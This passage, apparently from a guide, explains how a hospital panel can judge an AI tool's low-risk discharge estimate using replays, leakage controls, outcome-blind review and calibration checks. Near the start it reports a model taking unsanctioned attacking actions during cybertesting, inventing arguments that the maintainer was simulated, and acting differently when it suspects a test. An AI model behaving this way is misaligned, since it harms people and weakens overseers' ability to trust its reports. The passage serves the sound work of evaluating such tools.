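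Järviniemi and colleagues next made a single change, keeping the 16 facts and adding a section that told the model not to attack. It then attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Ignorance about the maintainer therefore cannot fully explain the attack, and an explicit instruction made a large difference, though it did not always work.

The incident also shows the danger of relying on one rerun. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the institute's 43 original runs. At that rate, a single rerun would have a 79% chance of showing none, and even five reruns would have about a 31% chance.

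A model may behave differently if it recognises the replay as a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised simulations too often. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, newer Anthropic models attacked less than Mythos 5 but more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment. A hospital should therefore send the tool exactly the input it first received, without mentioning a review.

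### When the original conditions no longer exist

The developer may have retired the model version that gave the 3%, or nobody may know which version it was. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) sent requests to whichever version of a model was "latest", and its main runs did not log which version answered. If the hospital's software did the same, the panel might not know which version to use for a replay.

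If the developer still has the old version, the panel may be able to have it run again. Otherwise the panel has to rely on the log. Running a newer version shows only what that version would answer. If it gives 9%, the old estimate may have been poor for its time, or the newer model may be better.

Another problem is that many AI tools search guidelines, patient records or the web before answering, and a search today may return information from after the cut-off. Filtering by date does not reliably prevent this. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google and DuckDuckGo for information on about 390 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, asking only for pages from before each question opened. At least one page contained major information from after that date for 71% of the questions on Google and 81%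 on DuckDuckGo. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% and 55%, respectively.

Some of these pages were old but had been updated, such as a 2017 missile-tracking database that included launches up to 2023. Other old articles had sidebars with recent news, and some pages carried the wrong date. A model could also infer that there had been no war between the United States and Iran by 2024 from a timeline of their conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned none.

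El Lahib and colleagues then tested how much the later information helped a language model on 93 questions. With clean documents, its Brier score was 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. With documents that contained major leaks, the score improved to 0.11.

At the hospital, a fresh search of the patient's record might return the emergency readmission. A discharge guideline that managers rewrote because of this injury would also leak information about the outcome, though less obviously. It is safest to use saved copies of the documents the tool originally retrieved.

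Even the date can reveal something about the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) uses the example of whether Queen Elizabeth II would reach 100, which she would have done in 2026. A forecaster told that its answer is being checked in 2025 can infer that she did not, because only her death could have settled the question that early. The replay should therefore give the tool the original date.

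### Models that already know what happened

A newer model's training data may include the outcome. This is unlikely for an ordinary patient if the developer trains only on public text. But the case might have reached the news, as some of the VioGén killings did, or the hospital might have retrained its tool on last year's records, including this patient's.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, offer a simple model of the effect:

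forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and w is how far the leaked information pulls the forecast towards it. If the honest forecast is 3% and the patient deteriorated, a w of 0.1 gives 12.7%. A w of just over 0.02 is enough to reach the 5% threshold. A panel could easily take the higher figure as proof that a competent tool would have admitted the patient.

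Telling a model to ignore what it knows only partly solves this. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions. The models did much better on questions whose answers they could have seen in training. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 removed 48% of that advantage. The instruction removed more of it on business questions (91%) than on politics questions (33%), perhaps because the news covers elections so heavily.

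The models' written reasoning rarely revealed the leak. Models trained specifically to reason step by step wrote reasoning that appeared to respect the date limit 98.8% of the time, but they kept a larger advantage than the other models did.

Zhang and Stadie show that a model can score better on older questions even when the answers were not in its training data. They scored five leading models only on questions settled after the models' training data ended. Four still did better on the earlier questions, probably because their training data was more informative about events close to its end date. Using stricter methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the dates they tested in five models that a simple comparison of scores on older and newer questions would have made look suspicious.

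This distinction matters less for a hospital review, because a newer model's general knowledge of later events, such as a flu outbreak that began the next week, is as inadmissible as knowledge of the injury. If the original version is gone, a related model whose training ended before the advice was given is a better substitute than the newest one, though it cannot show what the original would have said.

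Researchers are trying to build models that use only evidence from before a given date. *TEMPO* (2026) describes training a model to do this, and *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes checking each claim in a forecast's reasoning for later knowledge. A panel should be cautious about relying on the second method alone, because later knowledge can influence a forecast without appearing in its reasoning.

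If the outcome is in the case file, the panel can remove it instead of asking the model to ignore it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked two models to make decisions about people as if those people's race and gender were unknown. The instruction more than doubled the gap between the models' answers and those of a copy that had never been given this information. Querying the copy avoids the problem because it doesn't have the information.

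### Asking the AI to explain its answer

If a panel asks a language model why it said 3%, the model writes a new explanation from the text it is given, because it normally has no record of its earlier calculation to consult. If the question mentions the injury, the explanation may reflect that too.

The replays of Mythos 5 show how misleading such answers can be. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often argued that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant showed that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In versions with more of the added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task.

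Reasoning that the tool wrote before giving its estimate is more useful, because it dates from before the cut-off. It might show, for example, that the tool treated a missing blood test as normal. But it may leave out something that influenced the answer, as the forecasting models' reasoning did.

The panel can test the tool's explanation by changing the fact it relies on. If the explanation for a 3% estimate was that the patient's temperature was normal, the panel can enter a high temperature and run the case another 200 times. If the estimates do not change, temperature was probably not the reason.

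## Protecting the panel's judgment from the outcome

The panel now has a timeline and a set of replays, but its members probably also know that the patient suffered a permanent injury. Several methods can limit how much this knowledge affects their judgment. The quickest take a few minutes and help somewhat. Outcome-blind review, in which the people judging do not know how the case ended, should be more effective but takes much more work.

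Kneer and Skoczeń compared three of the easier methods in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*. They ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants in total and registered their plans before collecting the data.

### From a flood to blame

In the first experiment, 169 Americans read about Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer who houses her fruit pickers beside a river. The river flooded two years ago, and she has taken precautions since. This year she believes there will be no flood, so she spends the money on the workers' kitchens instead. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the lodgings, killing a worker and his two children.

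Participants estimated how likely a flood had been and rated how far Ms Russel had good reason to expect none. They also rated her negligence (whether she should have been aware of a substantial risk), her blameworthiness and the punishment she deserved. Those who read about the deaths judged her more harshly on every question. The differences were d = 0.66 for the probability of a flood, 0.61 for negligence, 0.70 for blame and 1.18 for punishment.

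Kneer and Skoczeń then analysed how the outcome affected blame. People who read about the deaths thought Ms Russel had less reason to feel safe. They were therefore more likely to think that she should have been aware of the risk, and they blamed her for missing it. Once the analysis accounted for these two judgments, the outcome had no significant further effect on blame. However, about two thirds of the outcome's effect on punishment was direct.

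This kind of analysis relies on correlations between people's answers, so it cannot prove that they reasoned in that order. Some may have decided on blame first, as in the drawbridge experiment. One of the three remedies provides a stronger test by fixing the probability and seeing whether the harsher judgments disappear.

### Comparing a lucky case with an unlucky one

Another 84 people read both versions side by side, with the flood hitting only one of the two farmers. The effect of the outcome fell to 0.49 for blame and 0.63 for punishment. About 80% of participants gave the two farmers flood probabilities within five percentage points of each other, and a similar share rated them equally negligent, but only 49% thought they deserved the same punishment.

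Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that most people do not believe the outcome should change judgments of probability or negligence, so people who see only the unlucky case make a mistake by their own standards. Some participants may have matched their answers to look consistent, but that would not explain why so many still gave different punishments.

Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, had earlier found the same pattern using a story about a mother who leaves her two-year-old son beside a full bath for five minutes. In one version the boy drowns, and in the other he is fine. Participants who saw only one version judged the unlucky mother more harshly, but the great majority of those who saw both judged the two mothers equally blameworthy. Kneer and Machery also cite surveys in which between 63% and 90% of people rejected the general idea that bad luck makes someone more blameworthy.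 This seems to conflict with the replication of the heart surgery experiment, in which hardly anyone thought a reviewer should ignore the outcome. But that question was about the quality of a decision, and people may apply a different standard to moral questions.

Most patients with the same estimate as the injured patient stay well, so the hospital can use a real case for comparison instead of inventing one. A panel that has to rate one of those patients' discharges alongside the injured patient's will find it harder to call only the injured patient's discharge careless.

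### Three remedies

The experiments on the three remedies all used the story of Ms Russel. In the experiment on estimating first, 175 people estimated the probability of a flood before learning how the season ended, and then answered all the questions. In the experiment on imagining other outcomes, some of the 321 participants read both endings and then learned which one had happened. In the experiment on probability stabilising, 169 people read that an expert witness had told a court there was a 5% chance of a flood that year.

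Kneer and Skoczeń repeated everything with a second story, in which a man tests a repaired car by speeding through a junction that is usually deserted. He either meets nobody or hits another car and injures its driver. The table gives the effect size (d) of the outcome on blame and punishment in both stories.

| Method | Flood: blame | Flood: punishment | Car: blame | Car: punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
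| None | 0.70 | 1.18 | 0.52 | 1.45 |
| Both cases side by side | 0.49 | 0.63 | Below 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Estimating first | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Imagining another outcome | 0.48 | 0.44 | Not significant | 0.91 |
| Probability stabilising | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.12 |

Estimating the probability before learning the outcome was the weakest remedy. When Kneer and Skoczeń combined the two stories, it did not significantly reduce the outcome's effect on judgments of negligence or blame. Participants had recorded a probability beforehand, but they still judged Ms Russel after learning about the deaths. A panel that records only a probability beforehand could face the same problem, so it should also rate the decision before learning the outcome.

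Probability stabilising worked best on the judgments that matter most for negligence. In the flood story, it reduced the outcome's effect on perceived probability from 0.66 to 0.10 and on negligence from 0.61 to 0.28. This supports the idea that an inflated probability causes much of the harsher judgment, and it fits the lack of outcome bias in the headache case that Plaum and colleagues tested.

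Imagining another outcome worked about as well for blame and better for punishment. It also made the effects on probability and negligence too small to detect in both stories. It takes little effort, since somebody only has to write a paragraph in which the patient goes home and returns to work.

None of these remedies removed the effect completely. The remaining effect of 0.28 on negligence after stabilising was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.6, so a moderate effect could remain. More than half of the participants still put the probability of a flood above the 5% an expert had just given them. Kneer and Skoczeń suggest making the figure more prominent, and a panel could print it beside every question. The participants were members of the public answering online, who would never meet the farmer or the bereaved family.

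### Whose probability?

A stabilising figure helps the panel judge the discharge. If the figure is the 3% estimate itself, it doesn't help the panel judge that estimate, because the panel would be checking the estimate against itself.

A developer might offer to supply the figure because it knows the tool best. If the developer says 3% when the true rate among these patients is 8%, the panel will excuse an estimate that was badly wrong. A wrong figure does more harm when the method is more effective. Kneer and Skoczeń themselves warn that experts' figures have so much influence that courts should choose the experts carefully.

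An independent expert who has counted what happened to earlier patients would be a better source for the figure. If 300 of 10,000 patients with a 3% estimate deteriorated, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.7% to 3.3%, and the panel can treat the risk for the group as settled. If the hospital has followed only 100 patients and three deteriorated, the interval is about 1% to 8%. The expert should then give this range, which includes the 5% admission threshold, because 3% alone would make the panel far too confident. The expert should also say which patients the count covers.

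### Why telling reviewers to ignore the outcome does little

Telling reviewers to ignore the injury is easy but may not work. The judge's warning in the drawbridge experiment made no detectable difference. Kneer and Skoczeń also cite a 1996 study by Pohl and Hell in which explaining hindsight bias to people did not reduce it.

One reason is that a reviewer who tries to ignore the injury still has to work out what the risk would have looked like without it. By then, knowing about the injury has already made some of the notes seem more important than others. The instruction gives the reviewer neither another figure to start from, as the expert's 5% did, nor a description of another ending. The drawbridge students had to imagine alternatives themselves, whereas the participants in the flood experiment read one in full. Many reviewers will also believe they have already ignored the outcome, as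 half of the students Baron and Hershey questioned did.

Instructions have some effect. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, asked people for three probability judgments in a row. When participants first answered with hindsight and were then told to answer with foresight, their probabilities fell. But in the same experiment, people who knew the outcome and had to answer as if they did not still showed the usual hindsight bias.

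Asking panel members for their reasons might help more. Kneer and Skoczeń cite a 1988 experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which giving reasons reduced hindsight bias in neuropsychological diagnosis. However, the Dutch supervisors who wrote comments on their trainees' reasoning did not change their marks afterwards, so written reasons alone will probably not help a panel much.

### Outcome-blind review

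Reviewers who don't know about an injury don't have to try to ignore it. Researchers have tried withholding the outcome in malpractice cases, where the usual expert witnesses know both the outcome and which side is paying them. In *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010) sent six CT studies to radiologists who did not know the clinical outcome or that there was a lawsuit. The study tested whether these radiologists could identify the findings that expert witnesses had called critical. If most of them miss those findings, it is hard to argue that a competent radiologist would have caught them.

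Graber, Hartz and colleagues, in *An Alternative Method of Determining Standard of Care*, proposed surveying ordinary physicians instead of relying on hired experts. They summarized the medical record from a lawsuit about a hospital patient with abdominal pain and asked other physicians to judge the care. A survey like this shows how much competent doctors disagree, which a single expert witness cannot show.

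At the hospital, an outcome-blind review could work like this:

1. A coordinator who is not on the panel prepares each file in two parts. The first part ends at the AI's estimate and the second at the discharge.
2. Each reviewer reads the first part, without the AI's estimate, and writes down a probability that the patient will deteriorate within 48 hours. The reviewer then sees the estimate and rates how reasonable it was.
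3. The reviewer reads the second part, rates the decision to send the patient home and gives reasons.
4. The coordinator collects everyone's answers before the panel discusses the case. After the discussion, reviewers may submit a second set.
5. The coordinator discloses the outcome, and reviewers record any change of mind and the reason for it.

Reviewers hide the AI's estimate from themselves in step 2 because they might otherwise start from 3% and adjust too little. Step 4 stops the first or most senior speaker from setting everyone's answer. It also creates a record, which the panel will need because people misremember their own expectations as closer to the outcome, as *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found. Committing to an answer may also make the outcome less likely to sway reviewers, as it may have done in the focus groups run by Hadjioannou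 and colleagues.

A panel that meets only after injuries will guess that the patient came to harm, even if the file omits the outcome. The coordinator can prevent this by mixing in two other kinds of file. Decoy files describe patients whose cases ended well, so reviewers can't treat the existence of a review as evidence of harm. Control files describe patients who got the same estimate as the injured patient, went home and stayed well. They show how reviewers judge the same advice when nothing went wrong.

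### Ten files and six reviewers

Suppose the coordinator prepares ten files. One is the injured patient's. Five are controls, which the coordinator picks at random from the patients with a 3% estimate who stayed well, before reading any of their notes. The other four are decoys with different estimates. The coordinator includes one decoy in which a doctor broke the rule by sending home a patient with a 7% estimate, to check that the reviewers can recognise a poor decision when no injury followed.

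Six reviewers work through the files separately. The table shows their answers for the injured patient.

| | Before disclosure | After disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' own estimates | 2%, 3%, 4%, 4%, 6%, 10% | 3%, 5%, 8%, 8%, 10%, 15% |
| Median | 4% | 8% |
| Reviewers who find the discharge acceptable | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The reviewers' median estimates for the five controls are 2%, 3%, 3%, 4.5% and 5%. The injured patient's 4% is the third highest of the six, so the reviewers did not consider this patient's risk unusual before they learned the outcome. Afterwards, their median estimate for the patient doubled and crossed the admission threshold, although the file had not changed. The panel's report should therefore use the 4% and the five favourable ratings as its findings, and give the later answers separately.

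A reviewer may have a good reason to change their mind. Knowing about the injury might lead them to notice an abnormal reading in the file that everyone had missed. The panel should then look for the same reading in the controls. If three of the five patients who stayed well also had it, it was not much of a warning sign.

If the injured patient's file had received the highest of the six estimates, that would have been only weak evidence against the tool, because an ordinary file would come top one time in six by chance. With 19 controls instead of five, that chance would fall to one in 20. Agreement between reviewers also doesn't prove that they are right, since they could all be missing the same thing as the tool.

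This procedure takes a lot of staff time. If each file takes two hours to prepare and 20 minutes for each reviewer to judge, ten files need 40 hours, compared with four hours for the injured patient's file alone. Using other patients' records also raises privacy questions. A hospital might reserve the full procedure for serious or disputed cases. In other cases, it could give the panel an independent figure, one control file and a written alternative ending.

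### How the outcome gets out

Even with decoys, reviewers may recognise the case. Staff at a small hospital will probably have heard about the injury, so the hospital may need reviewers from elsewhere. Routine reviews of randomly chosen files would also help, because a review would no longer mean that something had gone wrong.

The files can also reveal what the panel is not supposed to know. *Standardisation of information submitted to an endpoint committee for cause of death* describes this problem in a trial of prostate cancer screening. A committee had to decide what each man had died of without knowing whether he was in the screening group, but small details in the case summaries, such as the order of tests and treatments, gave clues. The researchers asked the reviewers to guess each man's group, and then introduced stricter rules for writing the summaries.

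| Reviewers' guess | Screening group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules: "screening" | 21% | 2% |
| Old rules: "control" | 46% | 68% |
| Old rules: could not tell | 33% | 30% |
| New rules: "screening" | 9% | 6% |
| New rules: "control" | 46% | 46% |
| New rules: could not tell | 45% | 48% |

Under the new rules, a guess of "control" was equally common in both groups, so it no longer revealed anything. The hospital could run the same check by asking its six reviewers which of the ten patients came to harm. If they guessed at random, three or more would pick the right file only about 1.6% of the time. If they do much better than chance, the coordinator should ask what gave it away. Someone may have left a clue when preparing the file, or the patient may simply have looked the sickest, which is a legitimate finding.

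Removing the final diagnosis from a file is not enough to keep hindsight out. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) asked four language models to diagnose 1,053 emergency cases from different versions of the case file. The models were right 25.4% of the time with a version based on the triage record and the patient's earlier medical history. They were right 39.7% of the time with a summary that another model had written from the hospital's later notes, even though a filter had rejected summaries that gave away the diagnosis. With the history from the discharge summary, they were right 45.3% of the time.

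Deleting diagnostic terms from every version lowered all the scores but left the gaps about the same. Much of the information seems to lie in the writer's choice of symptoms to mention and in words such as "melena", a sign of bleeding in the gut. Rewriting the triage version as a story improved accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, so the style of the summaries does not explain the gap. But the triage version lacked the history that a doctor takes on arrival, and that history could legitimately have helped. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

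The coordinator should build files from original entries with their original times, not from a discharge summary or an incident report. An abstract like the one Graber and colleagues used is especially risky because it included the patient characteristics and decisions most likely to have influenced the outcome, and someone who knows the outcome may choose those differently. At the hospital, one person could select the ten patients, and another who does not know which of them was injured could prepare the files.

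### Language models as reviewers

A hospital might use a language model as an extra reviewer, since it could judge hundreds of control files cheaply. But the evidence on whether models show the same biases as human reviewers is limited and mixed. For example, the simulated ratings of the heart surgery were only weak evidence of fairness.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested models for hindsight bias with 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. The models estimated the probability of an outcome either without knowing what had happened or after being told and instructed to set that knowledge aside. Hindsight bias would have raised the estimates made with that knowledge, but they were slightly lower on average for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, as if the models had overcorrected.

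The instruction to set the outcome aside lowered Sonnet's estimates by 3.9 percentage points and those of Gemini at its higher setting by 0.9 points. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one did not reliably help. With Gemini at its higher setting, it raised the estimates made after learning the outcome by about 4.5 points relative to those made before.

These results may not apply to a hospital review. The situations were short, and nobody had to decide who was at fault. They were also public, so the models may have seen them in training. Jhang also cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues that did find shifts consistent with hindsight bias when models compared clinical timelines, a task closer to what a panel does.

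*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists weaknesses of models that judge other models' answers, including ignoring errors in the reasoning and attending only to whether the final result is correct. This resembles outcome bias. A model with this weakness might approve of a careless discharge because the patient recovered. Narrative style can also affect models' judgments. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), retelling personal conflicts in the third person changed 27.3% of the models' verdicts about who was to blame. All ten files should therefore use the same narrative style.

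A hospital can measure a model's outcome bias before relying on it. It can give the model the same file with a good ending, a bad ending and no ending, run each version 200 times and compare the ratings. A human reviewer can't be tested this way because they would remember the earlier versions. A model is also easier to blind than a colleague who has heard about the case, provided the outcome is not in its training data. Ratings that don't differ between versions can still be inaccurate, so the hospital should also check that the model can identify the poor decision among the decoys.

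### Hindsight in the draft report

Hindsight can also bias the write-up of the findings. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) includes a guide for marking passages in news articles that could bias readers. Its warning signs for hindsight bias include phrases such as "it was inevitable" and "they should have known", as well as text that cites early warnings but leaves out the uncertainty at the time. An editor can search a draft for the phrases but must know the whole file to notice a missing fact.

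Language models do not yet detect hindsight wording reliably. Two trained annotators and an adjudicator found it in 11 of 50 news articles. Six models given ten worked examples found it in an average of 7.5 articles, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, found it in only 1.7. The annotators agreed fairly well on which articles contained hindsight wording but often disagreed about which words showed it. Newer models may do better, and incident reports may be easier or harder to check than news articles.

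The outcome can also influence a draft that contains none of these phrases, as it did the Dutch supervisors' comments. A better check is to compare the draft with the answers the reviewers gave before they learned the outcome. If five of six found the discharge acceptable and the draft calls it careless, its author should have to name a fact, available before the patient went home, that justifies the change.

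## Judging the estimate, the threshold and the action separately

Five of the six reviewers found the discharge acceptable before they learned of the injury, but they may have had different reasons. One may have believed the 3% estimate, while another may have thought the risk was 6% but would still have sent the patient home. To decide what to fix, the panel needs separate findings on the estimate, the 5% threshold, the screen and the doctor's decision.

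It makes sense to start with the estimate, because the right decision depends on it. The reviewers' blind estimates ran from 2% to 10%, so the tool's 3% was within the range that competent doctors gave. An estimate of 0.1% would have been far outside it, and the panel would have had to ask why. But nobody has checked whether the reviewers' estimates are more accurate than the tool's. Other patients' outcomes are much stronger evidence of the tool's accuracy.

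### The tool's record

The panel can take everyone who got an estimate near 3% in the past year, count how many deteriorated within 48 hours, and compare the count with the number the estimates implied. For 10,000 patients, that number is 300. Chance alone will move the count up or down a little. Its standard deviation, which measures the typical size of these movements, is

√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 17,

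where n is the number of patients and p is the stated probability. If the tool is right, the count will fall within two standard deviations of 300 about 95% of the time, which means between 266 and 334. A count of 310 is therefore unremarkable. A count of 420 is seven standard deviations too high, so the tool is almost certainly miscalibrated.

Even then, 420 in 10,000 is 4.2%, which is below the admission threshold. The developer should correct the tool, but this patient would still have gone home under the corrected estimate.

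A short record is weak evidence of whether the tool's estimates are accurate. Among 100 patients, the estimates imply three deteriorations, and up to six would be unremarkable. If the true risk were 6%, there would still be six or fewer about 60% of the time. Among 1,000 patients, the estimates imply 30 deteriorations, give or take 11, whereas a true risk of 6% would produce about 60.

The hospital also has to find out what happened to the patients it sent home. If some deteriorated and went to a different hospital, the count will be too low. The count will vary by more than 34 if outbreaks make many patients deteriorate together.

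Treatment can also distort the record. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, point out that when treatment works, a model that correctly estimated patients' untreated risk can appear to have overestimated it. The same effect could hide an underestimate. Suppose doctors had admitted 1,000 of the 10,000 patients against the rule because they looked ill, and treatment cut their risk from 10% to 1%. The hospital would count about 10 deteriorations among them instead of 100. Its total of 310 would look reassuring, but without treatment there would have been 400. Neher and Wolfson propose using the records of similar untreated patients to estimate how the treated patients would have fared without treatment.

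### How a good average can hide a bad group

Now suppose the count is 310, but the panel looks separately at the 1,000 patients who take blood thinners. Of these, 90 deteriorated (9%), compared with 220 of the other 9,000 (about 2.4%). The tool gave everyone a risk of about 3%. If the injured patient took blood thinners, the tool's good overall record does not justify its estimate for that patient.

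Dawid's *On Individual Risk* gives an extreme example from weather forecasting. If it rains on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain matches the overall frequency of rain perfectly, but not the 100% frequency on odd-numbered days.

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, found offsetting errors in two publicly available models that check chest X-rays for fluid around the lungs. Neither model had a detectable error overall, but both gave probabilities 23 to 28 percentage points too low in a group containing 3% of the images, and 5 to 8 points too high in another group.

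The same researchers examined APACHE IVa, a score that American intensive care units use to predict deaths in hospital. Its average prediction was 5.4% in one low-risk group, where 2.4% of patients died, and 5.7% in a moderate-risk group, where 5.4% died. The predictions were nearly identical, but the death rates would fall on opposite sides of a 5% threshold. This part of the study was exploratory because the researchers planned it after they had seen the test data for another purpose. The error in the low-risk group remained significant under a much stricter test.

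A panel that searches for groups where the tool did badly is likely to find some by chance. If it tests 20 separate groups and the tool is right about all of them, there is about a 60% chance that at least one count will be more than two standard deviations from what it should be. Where the tool's estimates implied 30 deteriorations, chance could explain a count of 42, but 90 would be far too many. Modenesi and colleagues guard against this by using one set of records to form the groups and another to test them. They also don't test any group with fewer than 100 patients or fewer than 10 expected events. At an estimate of 3%, ten expected events means at least 334 patients.

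A clean audit result may not mean much either. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of how such audits fail, lists three possible explanations: there may be no disparity, the audit may have looked at the wrong features, or the group may have been too small to reveal a disparity. The printed output is the same in all three cases.

### Choosing the reference class

The panel's verdict on the estimate may depend on which group it compares the patient with. Here are four possibilities from the same year's records, assuming that the patient took blood thinners:

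| Reference class, among patients with an estimate near 3% | Patients | Deteriorated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 310 | 3.1% |
| Same complaint | 1,500 | 50 | 3.3% |
| Taking blood thinners | 1,000 | 90 | 9.0% |
| Same complaint, age, sex and fast pulse | 20 | 2 | 10.0% |

The last group resembles the patient most closely but is almost useless. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. One of its two deteriorations is also the injury under review, which drew attention to the group. Without that patient, the rate is 1 in 19, or about 5%.

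The blood thinner group is much more informative, if the panel can defend choosing it. Dawid offers a good standard for that choice: to test forecasters fairly, a reviewer should select cases using only the information the forecaster had, such as all the Tuesdays that followed two days of rain. The panel may therefore define a group by the patient's list of medicines if the list was in the record at 14:10, but not by "patients who looked pale", because the doctor wrote that note after the deterioration. The panel should also choose its groups before seeing their rates, or ask someone who has not read the case to choose them.

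Comparing the tool with another tool doesn't avoid this problem. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, notes that valid prediction methods can give very different risks for the same person because they use different risk factors. If a second tool gives this patient 9%, that alone doesn't show that the 3% was wrong.

A hospital can settle such a dispute by counting outcomes in a group of patients. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* proves that when two models disagree substantially about many people, the disagreement identifies a large group for which their average predictions differ. Counting what happened to that group will show that at least one model is wrong. The panel cannot test an estimate for one patient alone, so a critic who thinks the patient's risk was 9% should propose a rule that gives 9%, and the hospital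 should apply it to everyone. If the rule gives 9% to 1,000 patients whom the tool put at 3%, about 90 deteriorations would support the rule, about 30 would support the tool, and a count far from both would show that both were wrong.

This procedure brings the two models' estimates into agreement, but both could still be wrong about a particular person. The estimates may also still differ for a few people, and the paper suggests giving these cases extra attention, such as review by a panel of experts. A hospital could ask a senior doctor to see any patient whom two good tools place on opposite sides of 5%.

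*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem if we treat probabilities as the predictions of models, rather than assuming that each event has one true probability that the right class would reveal. A panel that accepts this must still decide which patients to count. It should report the rates for every group it chose in advance, since a finding that holds for only one of them is weaker.

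### Why a score for one case says little

A panel might hope to grade the estimate directly with the Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between estimates and results:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the estimate for patient i, and yᵢ is the result (1 or 0). Lower scores are better. The table shows the scores for a single patient whose true risk is 3%.

| Estimate | Score if the patient deteriorates | Score if the patient stays well | Average score |
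|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.9409 | 0.0009 | 0.0291 |
| 9% | 0.8281 | 0.0081 | 0.0327 |

The correct estimate scores better on average, but the wrong one scores better whenever the patient deteriorates. After one injury, the score favours the higher estimate whatever the true risk was, so it adds nothing to what the panel already knew from the injury.

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that an error in an estimate worsens its expected score by the square of the error. An error of six percentage points therefore worsens the expected score by 0.06², or 0.0036, while the outcome of a single case can change the score by 0.94. It would take about 130 patients for the expected advantage of the correct estimate to reach twice its standard error.

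Even over many patients, a low Brier score can be misleading when the harm is rare. If a tool gave all 10,000 patients a risk of zero and 300 deteriorated, it would score 0.0300, hardly worse than the 0.0291 for a correct estimate of 3%. The record test would expose the error. Hoessly also warns against comparing scores between different populations. A tool that estimates every patient's risk correctly scores about 0.03 where everyone's risk is 3% and 0.09 where it is 10%, so a worse score at another hospital may only mean that its patients are sicker.

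### Whether the threshold was right

In January 1944, a barge called the Anna C broke loose from a pier in New York, hit a tanker's propeller and sank. Nearby tugs could have kept her afloat if anyone had been aboard to raise the alarm, but the attendant had left 21 hours before. A court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner would be liable if

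B < P × L.

Under the Hand formula, a precaution should be taken when its burden is less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Hand decided that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

At the hospital, the precaution is admission. Suppose it costs £4,000 and averts an average loss of £80,000 if the patient deteriorates. The two sides of the formula are equal when P is 4,000/80,000, or 5%, which is the hospital's threshold. If the risk was 3%, the expected loss from sending the patient home was £2,400, less than the cost of admission, so sending the patient home was right. If the risk was 9%, the expected loss was £7,200, and the patient should have been admitted. If the risk was 4.2%, the rate implied by 420 deteriorations, the expected loss was £3,360, so sending the patient home was still right.

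An unneeded admission wastes £4,000, and a needed one saves £76,000, which is £80,000 less the £4,000 cost of admission. These figures match the 19 to 1 ratio behind the 5% threshold. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) likewise describes the threshold as the point where treating and not treating have equal expected utility.

These figures are uncertain, so the panel should check whether its conclusion survives reasonable changes to them. If an admission costs £3,000 to £5,000 and averts a loss of £60,000 to £100,000, the break-even risk is between 3% and 8.3%. Anywhere in this range, a patient at 3% could reasonably go home and a patient at 9% should always stay. The finding therefore depends on whether the estimate was right, and a more exact bed cost would not change it.

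The outcome can bias this calculation through L, which should be the average loss that admission averts among patients who deteriorate. Many of these patients suffer no lasting harm, and nobody knew at the time how badly this patient would fare. A permanent injury might cost £1 million, and a panel that used this figure for L would get a break-even risk of 0.4% and conclude that the hospital should admit almost everyone.

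P needs similar care. *Operational Agency* (2026), an article on AI and legal responsibility, points out that an AI's own risk assessments can supply the formula's probability, which courts have usually had to guess. Those assessments are helpful when the panel is judging what the doctor or the managers should have done with the estimate. To judge the estimate itself, the panel should use the rate from the tool's record instead.

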